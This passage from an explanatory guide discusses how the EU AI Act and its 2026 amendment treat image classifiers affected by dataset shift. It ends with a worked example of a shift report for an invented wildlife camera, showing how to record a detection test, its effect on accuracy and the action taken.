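The status of the monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from a service that tracks technology law, treats Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents, as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The amended law does not postpone these articles, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is hard to see how a regulator would enforce the duty in the meantime.

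The Act also exempts classifiers already on the market when its high-risk rules start to apply to them, unless their makers later make significant changes to their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is poorly suited to dataset shift, which changes the images but not the classifier. Mia's design, for example, was the same before and after the scanner update.

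The Act doesn't say what accuracy is appropriate or how to test robustness to a new camera. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail, and a company that follows the official ones can presume it complies with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one such standard, on quality management, as published. The others for high-risk systems were still in development.

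Classifiers outside medicine will often fall outside these rules. Under the 2026 amendment, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety doesn't perform a safety function, so the classifier that the Turkish factory uses to find blemishes on cooker hoods probably wouldn't count as high-risk. A camera trap that counts badgers probably wouldn't either. The amendment moves AI that protects workers from a machine to the separate law on machinery, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements, to apply by 2 August 2028.

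### A model shift report

None of these checklists and laws provides a form for recording an individual shift. A record should let another person repeat the comparison and see whether anyone measured the harm. The example below is for an invented wildlife camera.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3.2, in use since March 2026, no changes since |
| Reference set | 1,000 labelled validation images from 12 cameras, 10% taken at night. Accuracy 93.0% (day 95.6%, night 70.0%) |
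| Window | 500 images from camera 7, 1 to 14 November 2026, one image from each burst |
| Test | Maximum mean discrepancy on representations, 1,000 shuffles, p = 0.001. Alarm level 0.01. Fourteenth window tested this year, first alarm |
| Size of shift | Night images rose from 10% to 60% |
| Effect on accuracy | Measured on 200 randomly chosen images: 78%, a fall of 15 points (95% interval 9 to 21) |
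| Affected slices | Day 94% (75 of 80), night 68% (81 of 120) |
| Likely cause | Longer nights. A site visit found the flash working and the settings unchanged |
| Action | People label night images from 20 November. Retraining planned with 400 new night images, and a test on separate ones |
| Owner and next check | Site ecologist, 15 December 2026 |

A report should describe the size of the shift in terms that users of the classifier can understand, because a p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. "Night images rose from 10% to 60%" also lets the reader check the explanation for the drop in accuracy. If accuracy by day and by night had stayed at the reference values, the new mix would have given an overall accuracy of 80.2%. The longer nights therefore explain about 13 of the 15 percentage points lost, and the remainder is within the margin of error.

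If nobody has labelled any images, the entry for accuracy should give the estimate, the method and its assumption, such as "estimated at 82% from the share of low-confidence images, assuming that this share still matches the error rate". An entry of "unknown" is better than a blank, which a reader might take to mean that accuracy had not fallen.

The report should also state how many windows were tested. One alarm in 14 tests at the 1% level is more convincing than one in 500, where about five would occur by chance. Alarms that turned out to be harmless are also worth reporting, since they show which changes the classifier can handle.

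For a medical classifier, the effect should include sensitivity, specificity and the operating threshold, and the first field should include the scanner's model and software version. The images, or at least the scores and representations, have to be kept for as long as someone may want to repeat the analysis. The report should then go to the manufacturer and to other sites that use the same equipment, so that a hospital about to update its scanners can check its own threshold before using them on patients.
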